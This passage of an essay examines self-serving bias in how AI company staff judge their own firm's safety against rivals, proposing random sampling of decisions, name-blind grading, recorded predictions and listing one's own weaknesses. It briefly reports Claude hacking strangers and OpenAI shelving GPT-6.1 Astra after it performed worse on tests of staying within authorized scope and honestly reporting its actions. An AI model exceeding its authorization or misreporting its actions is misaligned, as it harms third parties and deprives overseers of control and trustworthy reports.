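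Calvin's next two items are the February policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker and has no binding rules for models used inside the company. Amodei said the company needed the flexibility. Both changes made things easier for Anthropic, so they count against it. But the experts behind the Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. This is evidence against any of the four being safe enough, but it mostly cancels out when comparing them.

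Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. One was a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim. A biased company would start with the more flattering explanation, as Anthropic did, but an honest one might also blame a faulty setup first. Another item was a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which, if true, means that every developer that thinks itself careful has to try to be first.

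The last example is Anthropic's draft bill, under which officials would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, examines a defense of it by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government has to be able to stop a model first and argue later. He thought the draft looked like a choice to prioritize business interests. Cimino also said Anthropic would revise the parts that override state law.

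Lobbying is an unusually good test of the lesser-evil argument. A company that loosens its own safeguards can say that its rivals left it no choice, but a law would bind the rivals too. A careful company held back only by competition should therefore want a strict law. Anthropic did well on this test in California, where Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, and less well with its federal draft. Fear of government abuse is a legitimate reason to want a weaker law, but a company that gives this reason can no longer blame only its competitors.

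A more basic problem with both lists is that Amodei and Calvin chose what to put on them. Suppose two companies each face 100 decisions a year in which safety would cost money. The careful one chooses safety 60 times and the careless one 20 times. Amodei could list nine good decisions at either company, and Calvin could list nine bad ones.

Nine decisions drawn at random would be far more informative. If Anthropic had chosen safety in six of them, an outsider who started at 40 percent should become about 98 percent confident that it was the careful kind, assuming the decisions were independent. METR's team inside the company could draw such a sample if someone had recorded the decisions as they came up. The sample would include cases that neither man mentioned. For example, Zarkesh writes that Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of what some business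 customers do with its models, and then reversed the decision under competitive pressure.

### OpenAI shelves a flagship model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorized, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done.

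OpenAI gave up an autumn launch while Anthropic was ahead. The setback turned out to be moderate, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited at most about six weeks longer than planned.

The decision also served OpenAI's interests. Businesses don't want a coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions, so a company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might have held the model back as a bad product. OpenAI was also in a weak position to risk an accident. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had discussed a security incident involving Hugging Face and one of OpenAI's model evaluations, along with early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Beaumont (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement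 came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

The decision is moderately good evidence that OpenAI is careful. Companies often sell products with known flaws, and Jain could have described the model's greater persistence as an improvement. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed whether its own staff kept using the model. The experts behind the Index had advised the company to assess the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's controls on models used internally.

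OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra tests whether staff at Anthropic judge other companies fairly. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". By that standard, OpenAI did the right thing. Someone who counts the Mythos delay as proof of Anthropic's character but dismisses the shelving of Astra as public relations needs to explain the difference. There may be one, since the Mythos delay was longer and Anthropic had no embarrassing test result to hide. But an unbiased person at Anthropic should have lowered their estimate of r_rival at least slightly by the end of September.

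### Taking the names off

The Index's experts knew which company they were grading, and names can influence even careful judges. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested this at a computer science conference in 2017. They assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names roughly doubled the odds that a reviewer would recommend a paper from a top company. If a reviewer who couldn't see the names had a 50 percent chance of recommending such a paper, one who could would have about a 68 percent chance.

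The institute could borrow this design. Its staff would rewrite every company's safety policy in the same format, replace each company's own terms with plain ones, and give half the experts a version without names. If Anthropic's policy got a B− with its name and a C without it, the difference would measure how much of the grade came from reputation. Removing names wouldn't always hide the company, because an expert may recognize a policy from a single unusual promise. It also wouldn't work for grading conduct, since everyone in the field knows, for example, which company refused the Pentagon.

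Anthropic's staff could try a version of this test by ranking the anonymous policies before ranking the companies by name. Anyone who ranked Anthropic first but its policy third would then have to say what else they knew in its favor. They might have a good answer, since people who work at a company see how it behaves when no policy applies.

### Writing predictions down

People who hold a flattering view of their company can usually explain away whatever happens next. Recording predictions in advance makes this harder. Staff at each developer could estimate the chance that their own company, and each rival, will do certain things in the next six months, such as weaken a safety commitment, release a model late because of a failed test, or disclose a serious incident. Someone outside these companies would keep the answers and judge which events had happened.

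If Anthropic's staff make 40 predictions about lapses at their own company and give each a 10 percent chance, they should expect about four lapses. Luck would be a poor explanation for ten, because if the estimates were right and the events independent, ten or more would happen only about once in 200 times. If the same staff gave each predicted lapse at OpenAI a 40 percent chance and only a quarter of them happened, they would have underestimated lapses at their own company and overestimated them at OpenAI.

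Old predictions are useful because they can be checked against what happened, as with Brockman's forecast in January 2018 that OpenAI was on course to solve safety within three years. Anthropic's staff missed a chance to make such a prediction before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If they had said in August how likely OpenAI was to cancel a flagship release after a failed alignment test, we could now check whether they had underestimated OpenAI.

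Predictions can be tested only if they concern events that happen fairly often. It would take a few dozen catastrophes to show whether an estimate of r_own was too low, and nobody can wait for that many. If a company's staff predict its small lapses well, there is some reason to trust their judgment about large ones, but small lapses and catastrophes may have different causes. Staff can also affect the outcomes they predict, though it does no harm if a recorded prediction leads an employee to work harder to prevent a lapse.

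### If a rival made the same argument

A quicker test needs no data. Someone who finds an argument for their company convincing can ask whether they would accept the same argument if a competitor made it about itself.

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposite results on whether it deters murder. People normally find the study they agree with more convincing. Asking participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, didn't reduce this bias. But it disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

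An Anthropic employee could imagine OpenAI saying that "you can't do safety from second place", or xAI arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If the argument sounds like an excuse coming from a competitor, the employee has been accepting it because of who made it. They could reply that Anthropic is more careful than xAI, and the Index supports them. But then the argument depends on that difference, and they need evidence for it that an outsider could check. To show that Anthropic is also more careful than OpenAI, which got the same grade for existential safety, they would need better evidence than the Index provides.

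### Listing the weaknesses in your own case

In their 1997 experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff also used the mock lawsuits between the motorcyclist and the driver to test a remedy for self-serving bias. After the students had read the file, the researchers told some of them about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case. These plaintiffs' predictions of the judge's award exceeded the defendants' by $4,674 on average, compared with $21,783 among students who weren't given these instructions. Of the pairs given the instructions, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the other pairs.

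Similar exercises have failed. As described earlier, telling students about the bias did not help by itself. In another of the experiments, students wrote the most convincing essay they could for the other side, and if anything the gap between the two sides grew. It may be easier to write a good essay for an opponent without believing it than to write down a real flaw in one's own position and then ignore it.

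The instructions should probably ask for only a few weaknesses. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to think of ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely, apparently because they found it hard to think of so many. An engineer who gets stuck after four weaknesses might likewise conclude that the company has hardly any.

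The students had known their side for about an hour and had only a small payment at stake, so the exercise could have a much weaker effect on people with careers and shares in a company. The students' 27 pages also included both sides' weaknesses, whereas an AI company's staff may not know about its worst problems, so they could start with a critic's list. Amodei has done some of the exercise in public by conceding three of Calvin's nine items.
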